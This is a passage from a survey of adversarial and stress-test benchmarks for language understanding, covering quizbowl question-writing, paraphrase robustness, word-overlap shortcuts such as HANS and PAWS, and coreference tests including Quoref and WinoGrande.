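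Some paraphrases keep the words that help a search engine find the answer. *A novel interface for adversarial trivia question-writing* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of changing "This man was inspired by the work of Toru Takemitsu" to "The work of Toru Takemitsu inspired this man". The new sentence has almost the same words, including the composer's name, so the change should make little difference to a search engine. Changing "its final movement" to "its finale" removes matching words, but they could describe hundreds of pieces. To fool a search engine, a writer usually has to replace the rare words, many of which are names.

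### The Brahms question, step by step

The writer of the question about Johannes Brahms did this twice. The system originally answered "Brahms" without reaching the title of the piece, *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The first edit replaced Karl Ferdinand Pohl's name with a description of his post, and the system then answered "Chopin", so it had probably been using Pohl's name to identify Brahms.

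The edit went beyond paraphrase, though, by removing the title and adding that the theme was called "Chorale St. Antoni" and that Ignaz Pleyel may have written it. These changes may have partly caused the wrong answer.

In the second edit, which is a cleaner test, the author added a sentence saying that the composer had turned the theme into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" while spending the summer in Tutzing. The system recognised the title and again answered "Brahms". When the author gave the title in the original German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", the system no longer answered correctly. A person who knows the piece could probably recognise it from either title, but "Haydn" is the only word that is the same in both.

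Replacing a name with a description didn't always fool the models, especially the recurrent network. In a question about the American politician Huey Long, one question writer changed "Charles Coughlin" to "a Catholic priest and radio show host". The network still answered correctly, and the writer gave up and submitted the question.

### Which words the models relied on

Wallace and colleagues measured how much of each finished question's wording also appeared in the models' training questions with the same answer. An overlap of 0.40 for single words, for example, means that 40% of the question's words also appeared in those training questions.

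| Measure | Adversarial questions | Regular questions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of single words | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Overlap of adjacent word pairs | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Overlap of named entities | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Named entities per question | 9.1 | 12.5 |
| Words per question | 107.1 | 133.5 |

The adversarial questions shared slightly more words and word pairs with the training questions than regular questions did. Only the overlap of named entities, such as people, places and titles, was lower. The adversarial questions also contained fewer named entities, partly because they were shorter. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 3.5 named entities per adversarial question that also appeared in the training questions, compared with 5.8 per regular question.

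This suggests that the models, especially the search system, relied on names more than on the rest of the wording. The named-entity overlap was 0.35 in questions written against the search system and 0.44, close to the figure for regular questions, in those written against the recurrent network. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the search system was more sensitive to specific words and the network to changes in phrasing. They thought the loss of names might also explain why questions written against the search system fooled other models.

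The evidence is indirect, because nobody tested what happened when only the names changed. The figures also cover only matches with earlier quizbowl questions, so they would exclude a name that a system had found only in Wikipedia. But obscure answers alone don't explain why the adversarial questions were hard, since their answers had appeared in an average of 14.9 training questions, compared with 16.9 for regular questions.

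### Whether the questions stayed fair

Rewriting a clue can also make it harder for people or introduce a mistake. In a clue about conic sections, the curves made by slicing a cone, one author removed the words "ellipse" and "parabola" and instead described the cone as a solid "whose area is given by one-third Pi r squared times height". The system's answer changed to "Sphere". The new clue was difficult, but it was also wrong, because that formula gives a cone's volume, not its area.

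The test with experienced players suggests that such problems were not common enough to make the questions unfair. Players were about as accurate on the adversarial questions as on the standard ones. They also answered the adversarial questions sooner, with an average of 41.6% of the question still unread, compared with 28.3% for the standard ones, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. However, the sixty adversarial questions used a mixture of devices, so the result doesn't show how people did on paraphrases alone.

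Programs could not do this rewriting reliably at the time. Wallace and colleagues tried an automatic paraphraser on the shortest sentences from quizbowl questions, and only 6 of 200 results kept all the original information. One result changed Percy Shelley's elegy on the death of John Keats into an elegy on the death of Percy Shelley.

### Neutral and targeted rewording

Quizbowl writers reworded clues until a model failed, so their questions don't show how much an ordinary paraphrase hurts a model's performance. Gan and Ng (2019), in *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, tested neutral and targeted rewording separately. They used SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages in which each answer is a stretch of text from the passage.

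For the neutral test, a neural network paraphrased the questions without access to the models under test. Gan and Ng kept a paraphrase only if two people agreed it meant the same as the original, which left 1,062 questions. Even a small change in wording could turn a right answer into a wrong one. When "What was happening to subscriber numbers" became "What was going on with subscriber numbers", one model's answer changed from "flattened" to "growth".

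For the targeted test, Gan and Ng rewrote 56 questions by hand. They expected models to look for a passage that shared many words with the question and then pick a nearby answer of the right type. So they reworded the questions using words that appeared near a wrong answer of the right type.

One passage says that *Doctor Who* instalments "have been televised since 1963" and that the series was filmed for high-definition television from 2009. When asked what year the programme was first shown in HDTV, a model correctly answered 2009. Gan and Ng reworded the question as "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?" The words "since" and "been televised" match the text beside 1963, and the model answered 1963 instead.

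The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer. DrQA and BiDAF are older reading-comprehension models without BERT's pretraining.

| Model | Neutral set, original | Neutral set, reworded | Targeted set, original | Targeted set, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.6% | 79.9% | 82.1% | 57.1% |
| DrQA | 67.3% | 65.3% | 71.4% | 39.3% |
| BiDAF | 67.8% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 30.4% |

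Neutral rewording lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points, while targeted rewording lowered it by 25 to 45. The targeted set has only 56 questions, but BERT's correct answers fell from 46 to 32 and BiDAF's from 42 to 17. Gan and Ng describe no independent check of these questions, so a few may differ slightly in meaning from the originals.

Retraining helped some models more than others. Gan and Ng added 25,000 automatic paraphrases that borrowed words from the passages in a similar way. BERT then got 39 of the 56 targeted questions right and BiDAF got 22, but DrQA improved by only one question, to 23. Accuracy on ordinary SQuAD questions fell by less than 1.5 points.

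### Rewording and later language models

The quizbowl questions became much less effective at fooling models as models improved. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, compared people's answers with those of models released up to 2024, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They estimated how likely above-average people and above-average models were to answer each question correctly. People's advantage on the quizbowl questions had shrunk sharply since 2020, to about 9 percentage points.

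More recent studies reword standard test questions and check whether the answers change. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues did this with 34 models in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). Scores fell, but the models' ranking stayed fairly stable.

Rewording questions can change many of a model's answers without changing its average score much, because the model may lose some right answers and gain others. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the verdict on a model's original answer (right or wrong) differed from the most common verdict across all the wordings.

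On the factual questions, a model could also decline to answer, and some of these changes were between a wrong answer and no answer. The small Qwen3 1.7B changed its verdict on 22% of the questions in one set, although it had answered only about 1% of them correctly, so most of its changes must have been of this kind.

The results for school mathematics are easier to interpret, because each answer was either right or wrong. GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of the original problems and averaged 89.7% across the wordings. On 15% of the problems, it got at least one wording right and at least one wrong. Some of the paraphrases may have been faulty, since human checkers disagreed with the automatic check of meaning on 2% to 8% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checking did not change their conclusions. Larger models and models that reasoned step by step were more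 consistent.

Scoring can also make models look more sensitive than they are. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked each question with 12 different sets of instructions. With a rigid scoring method, the accuracy of one small model, Gemma 2, ranged from 25% to 90% on a set of science questions. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, almost all of that variation disappeared. Human judges gave the same verdict under all 12 sets of instructions for 73% of the questions they checked, so some sensitivity remained.

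Stronger models can perform very consistently when only the instructions change. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 98.7% on an official law-school admission test with each of three kinds of prompt, though the test questions stayed the same.

Scores fall most sharply when a problem counts as solved only if a model gets every version right. By this measure, the score of Phi-4, a model with downloadable weights, fell from 93.4% to 38.2% on school mathematics in *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026). But the score is bound to fall as researchers add versions, and the study averaged about 20 per problem. Many versions went beyond paraphrase, such as retelling a problem from a farmer's point of view or turning it into a series of smaller questions. Only language models checked that the answers stayed the same. The models lost 11.7% of their correct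 answers when the only change was added blank space, so some of the failures had little to do with meaning or word choice.

More recent work uses a language model to do the targeted rewording. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that kept a question's meaning but led another model to a wrong answer. They tested only questions that a model had answered correctly in their original wording. With the larger version of the paraphraser, GPT-5 failed on 6% to 10% of these after one paraphrase, depending on the dataset. It failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 15% to 26% of the questions. Qwen2.5 3B, a much smaller model, failed on 38% to 48% after one paraphrase.

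Training seems to have improved the paraphraser's ability to preserve meaning at least as much as its ability to find weak points. On one dataset, this training raised the failure rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 34% to 55%. But only paraphrases that kept the original meaning could count as failures, and their share also rose, from 65% to 87%. Among those paraphrases, the failure rate rose much less, from roughly 53% to 63%. These figures also depend on another language model, which judged whether the meaning had stayed the same.

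None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 on reworded factual questions. *AlienBench* (2026) includes two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but asks them to invent a creature from another planet. Across six wordings of the request, GPT-6 Astra's average score for departing from familiar forms ranged from 2.13 to 5.07. The wording affected what the model wrote, but the variation doesn't measure error because a creative task has no single correct answer.

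## Word order and lexical overlap: the same words with a different meaning

Breakers could also keep nearly all of a sentence's words but change its meaning. "Bill bit John" and "John bit Bill" contain the same three words but describe different events. A model that only checks which words are present cannot tell the two sentences apart.

In the 2017 contest, Mahler and colleagues did this by swapping the clauses around "but", as in their pair about holiday cheer, whose two versions contain the same words. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word gets the same total for both, so it must give them the same label and get one wrong. Counting pairs of adjacent words hardly helps, because the only difference, punctuation aside, is that one version contains "money but" and the other contains "cheer but".

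The second clause usually carries the main point because, as Staliūnaitė and Bonfil explain, the first raises an expectation and the second denies it. In the original review, praise for the film's sentiments leads the reader to expect a favourable verdict, and the complaint that follows overrides it. But the last clause doesn't always determine the verdict. "Low on personality, but big on slogans" is still a criticism, because "big on slogans" is weak praise at best.

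### Changing who did what

Staliūnaitė and Bonfil also changed the grammatical roles in a sentence. They rewrote "Someone has to save us from Lawrence's onslaught of cinematic dross", from the original review, as "Lawrence is someone who has saved us from an onslaught of cinematic dross". Lawrence is the threat in the first sentence and the rescuer in the second, but both use forms of "save", "onslaught" and "dross". The team doesn't say how many systems this pair broke.

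The contest's question-answering task tested grammatical roles more directly. Each item had a sentence and a question about one of its verbs, such as "Who beat someone?", and the system had to find the answer in the sentence. Breakers could edit the sentence but not the question. For example, changing "Terry fed Parker" to "Parker was fed by Terry" reverses the order of the names without changing who did the feeding.

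Anderson, Blodgett and colleagues (2017), the task's only breakers, changed word order and prepositions, added "neither/nor" and other coordinated phrases, and put more words between related parts of the sentence. They also added dates and times, which gave the system more wrong answers to choose from.

They had to break only one system, a simple classifier supplied by Ettinger and colleagues. It considered only words within two grammatical links of the verb as possible answers, so a more complicated sentence could put the right answer too far from the verb to be considered. The organisers did not analyse the results, so the edits indicate what the team expected to be difficult, but not what broke the system.

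In ANLI, one passage defined melee weapons as those used in hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. A worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", and the model classified this as following from the passage. Every content word in the hypothesis except "good" comes from the passage, which may be why the model accepted it. The correct label is "contradiction", although Nie and colleagues report that one of the three people who checked it chose "neutral".

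### Clues that suggest the wrong kind of answer

Quizbowl writers found that a familiar clue could fail if an earlier one suggested the wrong kind of answer. Wallace and colleagues call this an entity-type distractor and found it in 7 of the 100 questions they sampled.

One question asked for the American president who had played the saxophone on *The Arsenio Hall Show*. The recurrent network had seen almost the same clue in training and had learned to answer "Bill Clinton". But this question began by saying that he "was edited to appear in the film 'Contact'", which made him sound like an actor, and the network answered with the actor Don Cheadle.

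### The overlap shortcut

Many models of the period seem to have learned that two texts with mostly the same words probably mean the same thing. In natural language inference, a model following this rule answers "entailment" when most of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. In paraphrase detection, it treats any two sentences with similar words as equivalent. The rule is useful because people often repeat words when they restate something, but it ignores who did what to whom.

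Naik and colleagues examined 100 errors by a recurrent network and attributed 29 to word overlap, more than to any other cause. For example, one premise was the question "could it not result in a decline in Postal Service volumes across-the-board?", and the hypothesis was "There may not be a decline in Postal Service volumes across-the-board." The network predicted "entailment", but a question about whether something might happen doesn't imply that it may not happen.

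The model also made the opposite error, answering "neutral" when a hypothesis followed from the premise but used different words. Besides negation, opposites and numbers, the causes were missing world knowledge (12%), ambiguity (6%), a premise much longer than the hypothesis (3%) and faulty grammar (3%). Naik and colleagues could not explain 26% of the errors. They based the categories on their own reading of the errors, without changing the sentences to see whether the model's answers changed.

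### How the stress tests were built

Naik and colleagues then built automatic tests for the most common kinds of error. The competence tests check whether a model can handle opposites and numbers. The distraction tests, on word overlap, negation and length, check whether irrelevant words change its answer. A final test introduces spelling mistakes.

The test of opposites is the most similar to the breakers' edits. A program replaces one word in a sentence with its opposite to make a contradiction, for example by changing "I love the Cinderella story" to "I hate the Cinderella story". Three people checked 100 of these pairs, and at least two of them agreed with the label for 86.

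The six models scored between 6.3% and 36.4% on the same kinds of text as their training data. On average, 86.4% of their errors were "entailment" answers, as expected if they relied on shared words.

Mahler and colleagues had some success with similar edits in the contest. They turned a complaint that a film "took every cliche" from a glossary into praise by changing "took" to "avoided", and all six systems got the new version wrong. All six also failed when they changed "harder" to "less" in "made me laugh harder than any movie". But changing single words often didn't work. Such edits made up eight of the 27 Ohio State pairs that broke no more than half of the systems.

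Naik and colleagues based their distraction tests on an idea from Jia and Liang, who had added distracting sentences to SQuAD passages in 2017. In inference, an extra sentence could change the correct label, so Naik and colleagues added a tautology, a statement that is always true. A hypothesis joined to a tautology by "and" is true exactly when the hypothesis alone is true, so the addition cannot change whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither.

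The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, which lowers the overlap despite the test's name. The length test adds the same phrase five times to the premise. The wording is odd, but people who labelled a sample from the word-overlap test agreed with the official labels 91% of the time.

Accuracy fell by 10 to 27 points on the word-overlap test, depending on the model. As in the negation test, the models wrongly answered "neutral" more often, probably because the two sentences looked less alike. These answers rose from about a third of each model's errors to between 43% and 86%.

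Nie and colleagues later ran the same tests on newer models. The table gives their accuracy on the same kinds of text as the MultiNLI training data.

| Model | Opposites | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| InferSent, an older recurrent network | 14.4% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa without ANLI training | 81.6% | 67.9% |
| RoBERTa with ANLI training | 85.9% | 67.4% |

RoBERTa did far better than InferSent on opposites but improved much less on word overlap. As with negation, training on ANLI made almost no difference to scores on the distraction test. RoBERTa still scored more than 20 points lower on it than on ordinary MultiNLI pairs, even though the added words contributed no meaning.

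### HANS: three versions of the shortcut

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* introduced HANS, a challenge set that a model relying on word overlap must fail. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen tested three versions of this shortcut. The broadest accepts any hypothesis made up of words from the premise. A narrower one requires the words to appear consecutively and in the same order in the premise, and the narrowest also requires them to form a complete grammatical unit there.

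| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| Subsequence | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The researchers wrote ten templates for each shortcut, five where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it doesn't, and generated 1,000 pairs from each template. They chose the words so that a model couldn't get the answer from the plausibility of the hypothesis. In "The lawyer visited the doctors", either could have visited the other, but if the pair were "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", a model could reject the second sentence just because books can't read.

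HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so guessing gives 50%. The BERT model, trained on MultiNLI, produced these scores.

| Shortcut | Hypothesis follows | Hypothesis does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | 98% | 16% |

BERT answered "entailment" almost every time, so its six scores average about 55%, close to what guessing would produce. It never gave the right answer when the hypothesis only swapped the subject and object, as in "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". On the ordinary MultiNLI test, it scored 84%. Three older models scored 11% or less on every type of pair in which the hypothesis didn't follow.

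*Right for the Wrong Reasons* shows why MultiNLI would encourage this habit. Only about 2,400 of its 392,702 training pairs have a hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. The overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 of them (about 89%) and the wrong answer for 261.

Even the 261 exceptions may not stop a model from learning the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to answer "contradiction" for these without learning anything about word order. But after BERT was trained on MultiNLI and 30,000 pairs built from the HANS templates, it got almost every HANS pair right.

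People found some of the HANS sentences difficult too. Crowdworkers were right 76% of the time, and three people with linguistics training were right 97% of the time. Some of the sentences are easy to misread, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", which a reader may at first take to mean that the actors presented the doctors. But the crowdworkers were about equally accurate when the hypothesis followed (75%) and when it didn't (77%), so they were probably not relying on the overlap shortcut.

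### Larger models and repeated tests

In *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, Chien and Kalita (2019) tested two sizes of BERT on HANS. The table gives each model's accuracy on examples where the hypothesis didn't follow from the premise.

| Shortcut | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 54.7% | 83.4% |
| Subsequence | 9.5% | 31.4% |
| Constituent | 4.9% | 44.7% |

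BERT-large was much better at using word order, but it still struggled with small words that change the logic of a sentence. "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author" doesn't imply that the actor helped anyone. All five models that Chien and Kalita tested, including BERT-large, got less than 3% of such examples right. They did much better when only one word changed. On another challenge set, built by replacing single words, BERT-base scored 92.2% and BERT-large 94.2%, so these models seem to have learned the meanings of words more readily than the effects of grammar.

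*Right for the Wrong Reasons* also tested BERT-base, but the model scored only 16% on the lexical-overlap pairs, compared with 54.7% in Chien and Kalita's test. On simple swaps of subject and object, it scored 0%, compared with 73% in theirs. In *UNMASK* (2026), which tests a method for finding and removing shortcuts, BERT-base scored 9.5% on the overlap pairs, plus or minus about 10 points.

All three models scored about 84% on MultiNLI, so models with similar scores on the ordinary test can differ greatly in how much they rely on overlap. A HANS score from a single trained model is therefore a poor guide to what BERT can do in general.

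### PAWS: paraphrases and near-copies

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tested the same shortcut in paraphrase detection. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words for different journeys. Quora Question Pairs, a widely used collection of questions from the website Quora, has only about 1,000 pairs with the same words in a different order, and 80% of them are paraphrases. The collection therefore gives a model few examples from which to learn that word order matters.

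To make more such pairs, the researchers used a program to label each word or phrase in a sentence by type, such as adjective or place name. The program then rearranged the words, putting each into a slot of the right type, and a language model picked the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?"

Most of these swaps changed the meaning, so the researchers also made paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. People corrected the grammar of the swapped sentences, and five raters judged whether each pair meant the same thing. The researchers kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. PAWS has 108,463 pairs, based on sentences from Quora and Wikipedia.

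The table gives accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS for models trained on ordinary Quora pairs, before and after the researchers added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data.

| Model | Ordinary Quora pairs | PAWS, before | PAWS, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag-of-n-grams | 83.2% | 29.0% | 30.0% |
| Recurrent network | 86.3% | 34.8% | 57.6% |
| DecAtt, which matches words but ignores order | 87.8% | 33.3% | 67.4% |
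| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 85.0% |

About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would score about 31%. All four models scored close to this before the extra training. A model that called no pair a paraphrase would score about 69%, so DecAtt's rise to 67.4% isn't evidence that it learned to tell the pairs apart. BERT reached 85.0%, which is evidence that it did learn this, and its accuracy on ordinary Quora pairs stayed the same.

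The Wikipedia part of PAWS gives a similar result. A model that always answered "not a paraphrase" would score about 56% on it. After training on these pairs, the bag-of-n-grams model scored 55.8% and DecAtt 57.1%, while BERT scored 90.4%. BERT could already use word order, but training on ordinary Quora pairs had not led it to do so for this task. The bag-of-n-grams model captures too little of the word order to learn this from any number of examples.

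### Word overlap in later models

Researchers still use HANS, but often with older models, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025), for example, uses it to test a version of Llama 2, which dates from 2023.

Models trained on inference pairs can still wrongly label a pair "entailment" when its sentences share words. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), such models gave that label to 94.7% of HANS pairs, although it is correct for only half of them. When the researchers added a diagram of each sentence's meaning, showing who did what to whom, the models instead labelled about 87% of the pairs "non-entailment".

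Large language models also seem to do better when two texts share more words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) compares inference pairs containing metaphors with paraphrased versions of the same pairs. The models usually did better on the originals, which had more overlap. But they also tended to do worse on longer sentences, so overlap may not explain the whole difference.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested whether models need word order to do well on inference tests. They shuffled the words within each premise and hypothesis and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained. Guessing among three labels gives 33% accuracy, so a model that scored 89% on normal text and kept half of its advantage would score about 61% on shuffled text.

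Four models with downloadable weights kept between 32% and 52% of their advantage on MultiNLI when answering without step-by-step reasoning. On the three rounds of ANLI, they kept at most 27%, and two of them were close to or below chance on A1 and A2. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute most of the difference between the datasets to MultiNLI's annotation artifacts, such as negative words in contradictions, which shuffling doesn't remove.

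These models can label many MultiNLI pairs correctly without using word order, so a high MultiNLI score is weak evidence that a model can identify who did what to whom. The models may well still use word order when processing normal sentences.

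## Coreference: working out who or what is meant

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same person or thing, as "Ann" and "she" normally do in "Ann said she was late". Readers connect them using grammar, the rest of the passage and sometimes common-sense knowledge, usually without noticing. A model that can't make these connections may still get many answers right with a simpler rule, such as choosing the nearest name or the one the passage mentions most often. To fool such a model, a writer needs a passage in which that rule leads to the wrong person or thing.

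Ettinger and colleagues used coreference to illustrate the contest's question-answering task. In their original sentence, the club UCD became Dublin champions "by beating St Vincents in the final", and the question is "Who beat someone?" The right answer is still "UCD" when the phrase becomes "when they beat St Vincents in the final". But "they" is now the subject of "beat", so a system may answer "they", which doesn't identify the winner. Answering with the nearest team name, St Vincents, would be worse because that team lost.

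This was just the organisers' prediction. The task's only breakers listed pronouns among their methods, but there are no published results for them.

### Pronouns, names and family relations

ANLI provides much more evidence. Williams and colleagues divided its reference pairs into three types: coreference between different expressions, information about names, and family relations.

In one passage, a tutor called Tim "could not get through to him", meaning a student, and had to give up. The worker wrote the hypothesis "Tim gave up on her eventually." The model accepted this, although the student is male. The rest of the hypothesis fits the passage, so a model that ignores the pronoun will get the pair wrong.

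A worker wrote an example about a record called *Never Shout Never* by an act of the same name. This entails the hypothesis that Never Shout Never has a self-titled record, but the model predicted "neutral". A reader has to notice that the name refers to both the act and the record. In another example, the passage identifies Sir Hugh Montgomery's parents, and the hypothesis is that he had at least one sibling. The correct label is "neutral", but the model predicted "entailment".

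Some pairs take several steps to resolve. In the paper by Nie and colleagues, one news item describes a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch during a match and ends with "the crowd chanting its name". The worker wrote "The crowd believed they knew the name of the goose running on the field." This follows from the passage, but the model labelled it "neutral".

To answer correctly, a reader must first work out that "its" refers to the goose, although "crowd" is the closest noun before it. The passage also calls the goose "one bold bird" and "it", and uses "it" in idioms such as "shook it off", where the word doesn't refer to the goose. The reader must then take "they" in the hypothesis to mean the crowd, and infer that people who chant a name think they know it.

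The model could have gone wrong at any of these steps, and the worker blamed the word "believed", not the pronouns. A reader needs coreference to label this pair, but coreference may not have caused the error.

### Reference in the three rounds of ANLI

The table shows how often each type of reference mattered in the development pairs. A pair can belong to more than one type.

| Type | A1 | A2 | A3 |
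|---|---|---|---|
| All reference pairs | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |
| Coreference | 15.8% | 22.7% | 25.5% |
| Names | 12.5% | 11.2% | 1.9% |
| Family relations | 1.0% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

Williams and colleagues think names became less common in A3 because of the new kinds of text. Coreference grew as a share of the pairs, but not as a share of all the hypotheses workers tried. The same rough calculation as for numbers gives 2.9 coreference breaks per 100 hypotheses in A1, 1.8 in A2 and 2.2 in A3. Numerical breaks fell by a larger proportion between A1 and A2, so coreference seems to have stayed useful to workers longer than numbers did.

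These percentages depend heavily on the annotator. When a second expert tagged 200 pairs, agreement on the reference category (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.27. It was 0.85 for family relations but 0.02, barely above chance, for names. In an earlier, smaller count, Nie and colleagues found reference in 13%, 20% and 18% of examples from the three rounds.

Williams and colleagues concluded that reference was the hardest category for models overall, but their detailed figures don't support this. The column headed "reference" in their summary table contains the numbers that the detailed breakdown gives for basic inferences, such as negation and comparison. The summary's headings are probably wrong, since the averages in the breakdown are consistent with its figures for each subtype.

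According to the breakdown, the RoBERTa model from A3 gave the correct label an average probability of 0.45 on reference pairs and 0.41 on basic ones. Among the reference pairs, the average was 0.42 for coreference and 0.56 for names. But about nine in ten name pairs came from A1 and A2, and the model had trained on other examples from those rounds. On A2 alone, it did slightly worse on names than on coreference.

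### Quoref: questions that depend on coreference

*Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) tested coreference more directly, with more than 24,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Crowdworkers looked for expressions that referred to the same thing and wrote questions that connected them. In one paragraph, Hippolyta has a daughter, Diana, who later "defies her mother". The question is who is defied by her daughter, so the reader has to work out that "her mother" is Hippolyta.

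As in DROP, workers could submit a question only if a model failed to answer it. The model was a version of BERT trained on SQuAD. The researchers didn't expect it to be good at coreference, but it could answer questions whose wording obviously matched the passage, which helped workers avoid writing such questions.

This didn't remove every giveaway. The researchers judged that 78 of 100 sampled questions needed coreference. One of the others asked which city had been bombed, but the paragraph mentioned only one city, Bristol.

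People scored 93.4 on F1, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. The best model, XLNet, scored 70.5. BERT scored 66.4 after training on Quoref.

Some of BERT's success probably came from favouring the main character. The correct answer was the first or most frequently mentioned entity in 51% of the development questions BERT got right and 12% of those it got wrong. BERT answered 58% of the development questions exactly right overall. Together, these figures imply that it was right about 86% of the time when the answer was the first or most frequent entity, but only about 44% of the time otherwise.

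Questions about a main character may also be easier for other reasons, so the gap doesn't prove that BERT was following a rule. But a version of BERT given the passage without the question almost always chose the most frequent entity, and scored 29.3. The evidence that models favoured the nearest entity is weaker. The nearest entity was the answer to 17% of the questions BERT got right and 6% of those it got wrong, in a sample of only 100.

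### A harder version of Quoref

By late 2020, a model called TASE scored about 85 on Quoref. In *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension*, Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020) questioned whether this meant it had mastered coreference. They trained a model on only the sentence in each passage most similar to the question, and it still answered 50.7% of the development questions. For example, one question asks who wants to quit their job, and the passage contains the sentence "Frankie calls up his employers to tell them he wants to quit the job".

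For a harder test, a computer science student wrote 200 new questions about the same passages. Answering each one required connecting expressions in different sentences. One passage describes the song "Diamonds" entering the Canadian Hot 100, then says "It remained atop of it for four consecutive weeks". To name the chart, a reader has to work out that the first "it" refers to the song and the second to the chart.

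The table gives F1 scores for the Quoref development questions and the new ones.

| Questions | TASE, Quoref | TASE, new | RoBERTa, Quoref | RoBERTa, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 84.1 | 66.5 | 79.6 | 64.4 |
| One-sentence model answers correctly | 94.8 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 84.2 |
| One-sentence model fails | 73.0 | 54.2 | 69.0 | 53.5 |

The new set contains fewer questions that the one-sentence model could answer, but this explains only about 5 of the 18 points that TASE lost. Most of the drop came from lower scores within each group, especially on questions that needed more than one sentence. The questions seem to have been fair, since the researchers checked 50 and found that a person could answer them all.

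Wu and colleagues automatically turned a collection of texts with marked coreference into about 19,000 questions. Training TASE on these before Quoref raised its score on the new questions from 66.5 to 73.0, but raised its score on the original development questions by only about a point.

### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences in which changing one or two words changes what a pronoun refers to. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the 1972 example by Terry Winograd that inspired the name: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" means the councilmen. If "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators.

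In 2011, Hector Levesque published a proposal to use such pairs to test machine understanding. The test takes one sentence at random from each pair and asks what the pronoun refers to. Always choosing the nearest candidate is right for one sentence and wrong for the other, so its expected score is 50%, the same as guessing. Any other clue that both sentences share fails in the same way.

The designers also excluded sentences that a program could solve by knowing which words often occur together. They rejected a pair about a racecar passing a school bus because "it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same texts.

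People were expected to score close to 100%. At a competition in 2016, no system did much better than chance. In 2018, systems based on BERT did no better on a version of the test than always giving the most common answer. Accuracy on the standard set of 273 sentences reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November. By the end of that year, the schemas no longer clearly separated people from the best models.

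### WinoGrande and word association

Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) reported the 90.1% result in *WinoGrande*, but they also questioned whether such scores were evidence of common sense. They cited a 2018 study that found word associations in 13.5% of the original problems. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the speaker has to get "it" either "removed" or "repaired". A model could choose "tree" for "removed" and "roof" for "repaired" because those words often go together, without working out what happened.

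Obvious associations of this kind can't explain a score of 90%. A model that solved all of the 13.5% and guessed on the rest would score about 57%. Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected there were also subtler patterns that people wouldn't notice.

Crowdworkers wrote pairs of sentences similar to Winograd schemas for a larger and harder test. Three other workers checked each problem and rejected those whose answers were unclear or could be guessed from obvious word associations. This left about 53,000 problems.

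The researchers then looked for hidden patterns. They trained RoBERTa on 6,000 of the problems and used it to convert the other 47,000 into lists of numbers. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers on random samples of these lists and tested each one on the problems outside its sample. A problem became a candidate for removal if at least three-quarters of the predictions for it were right. They removed up to 500 of the most predictable candidates per round and stopped when fewer than 500 qualified.

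In one of the removed problems, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones because "he" was very weak. A classifier could match the negative word "weak" to the less successful climber.

The filtered set contained 12,282 problems. People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande, while the best models scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much training data they had. The filtering probably caused part of this gap, since RoBERTa, which supplied the lists of numbers, was also among the best models tested. The filtering also removed one problem from some pairs, leaving about a third of the problems without a partner. For those, the paired design no longer guarantees that a simple rule will be right only half the time.

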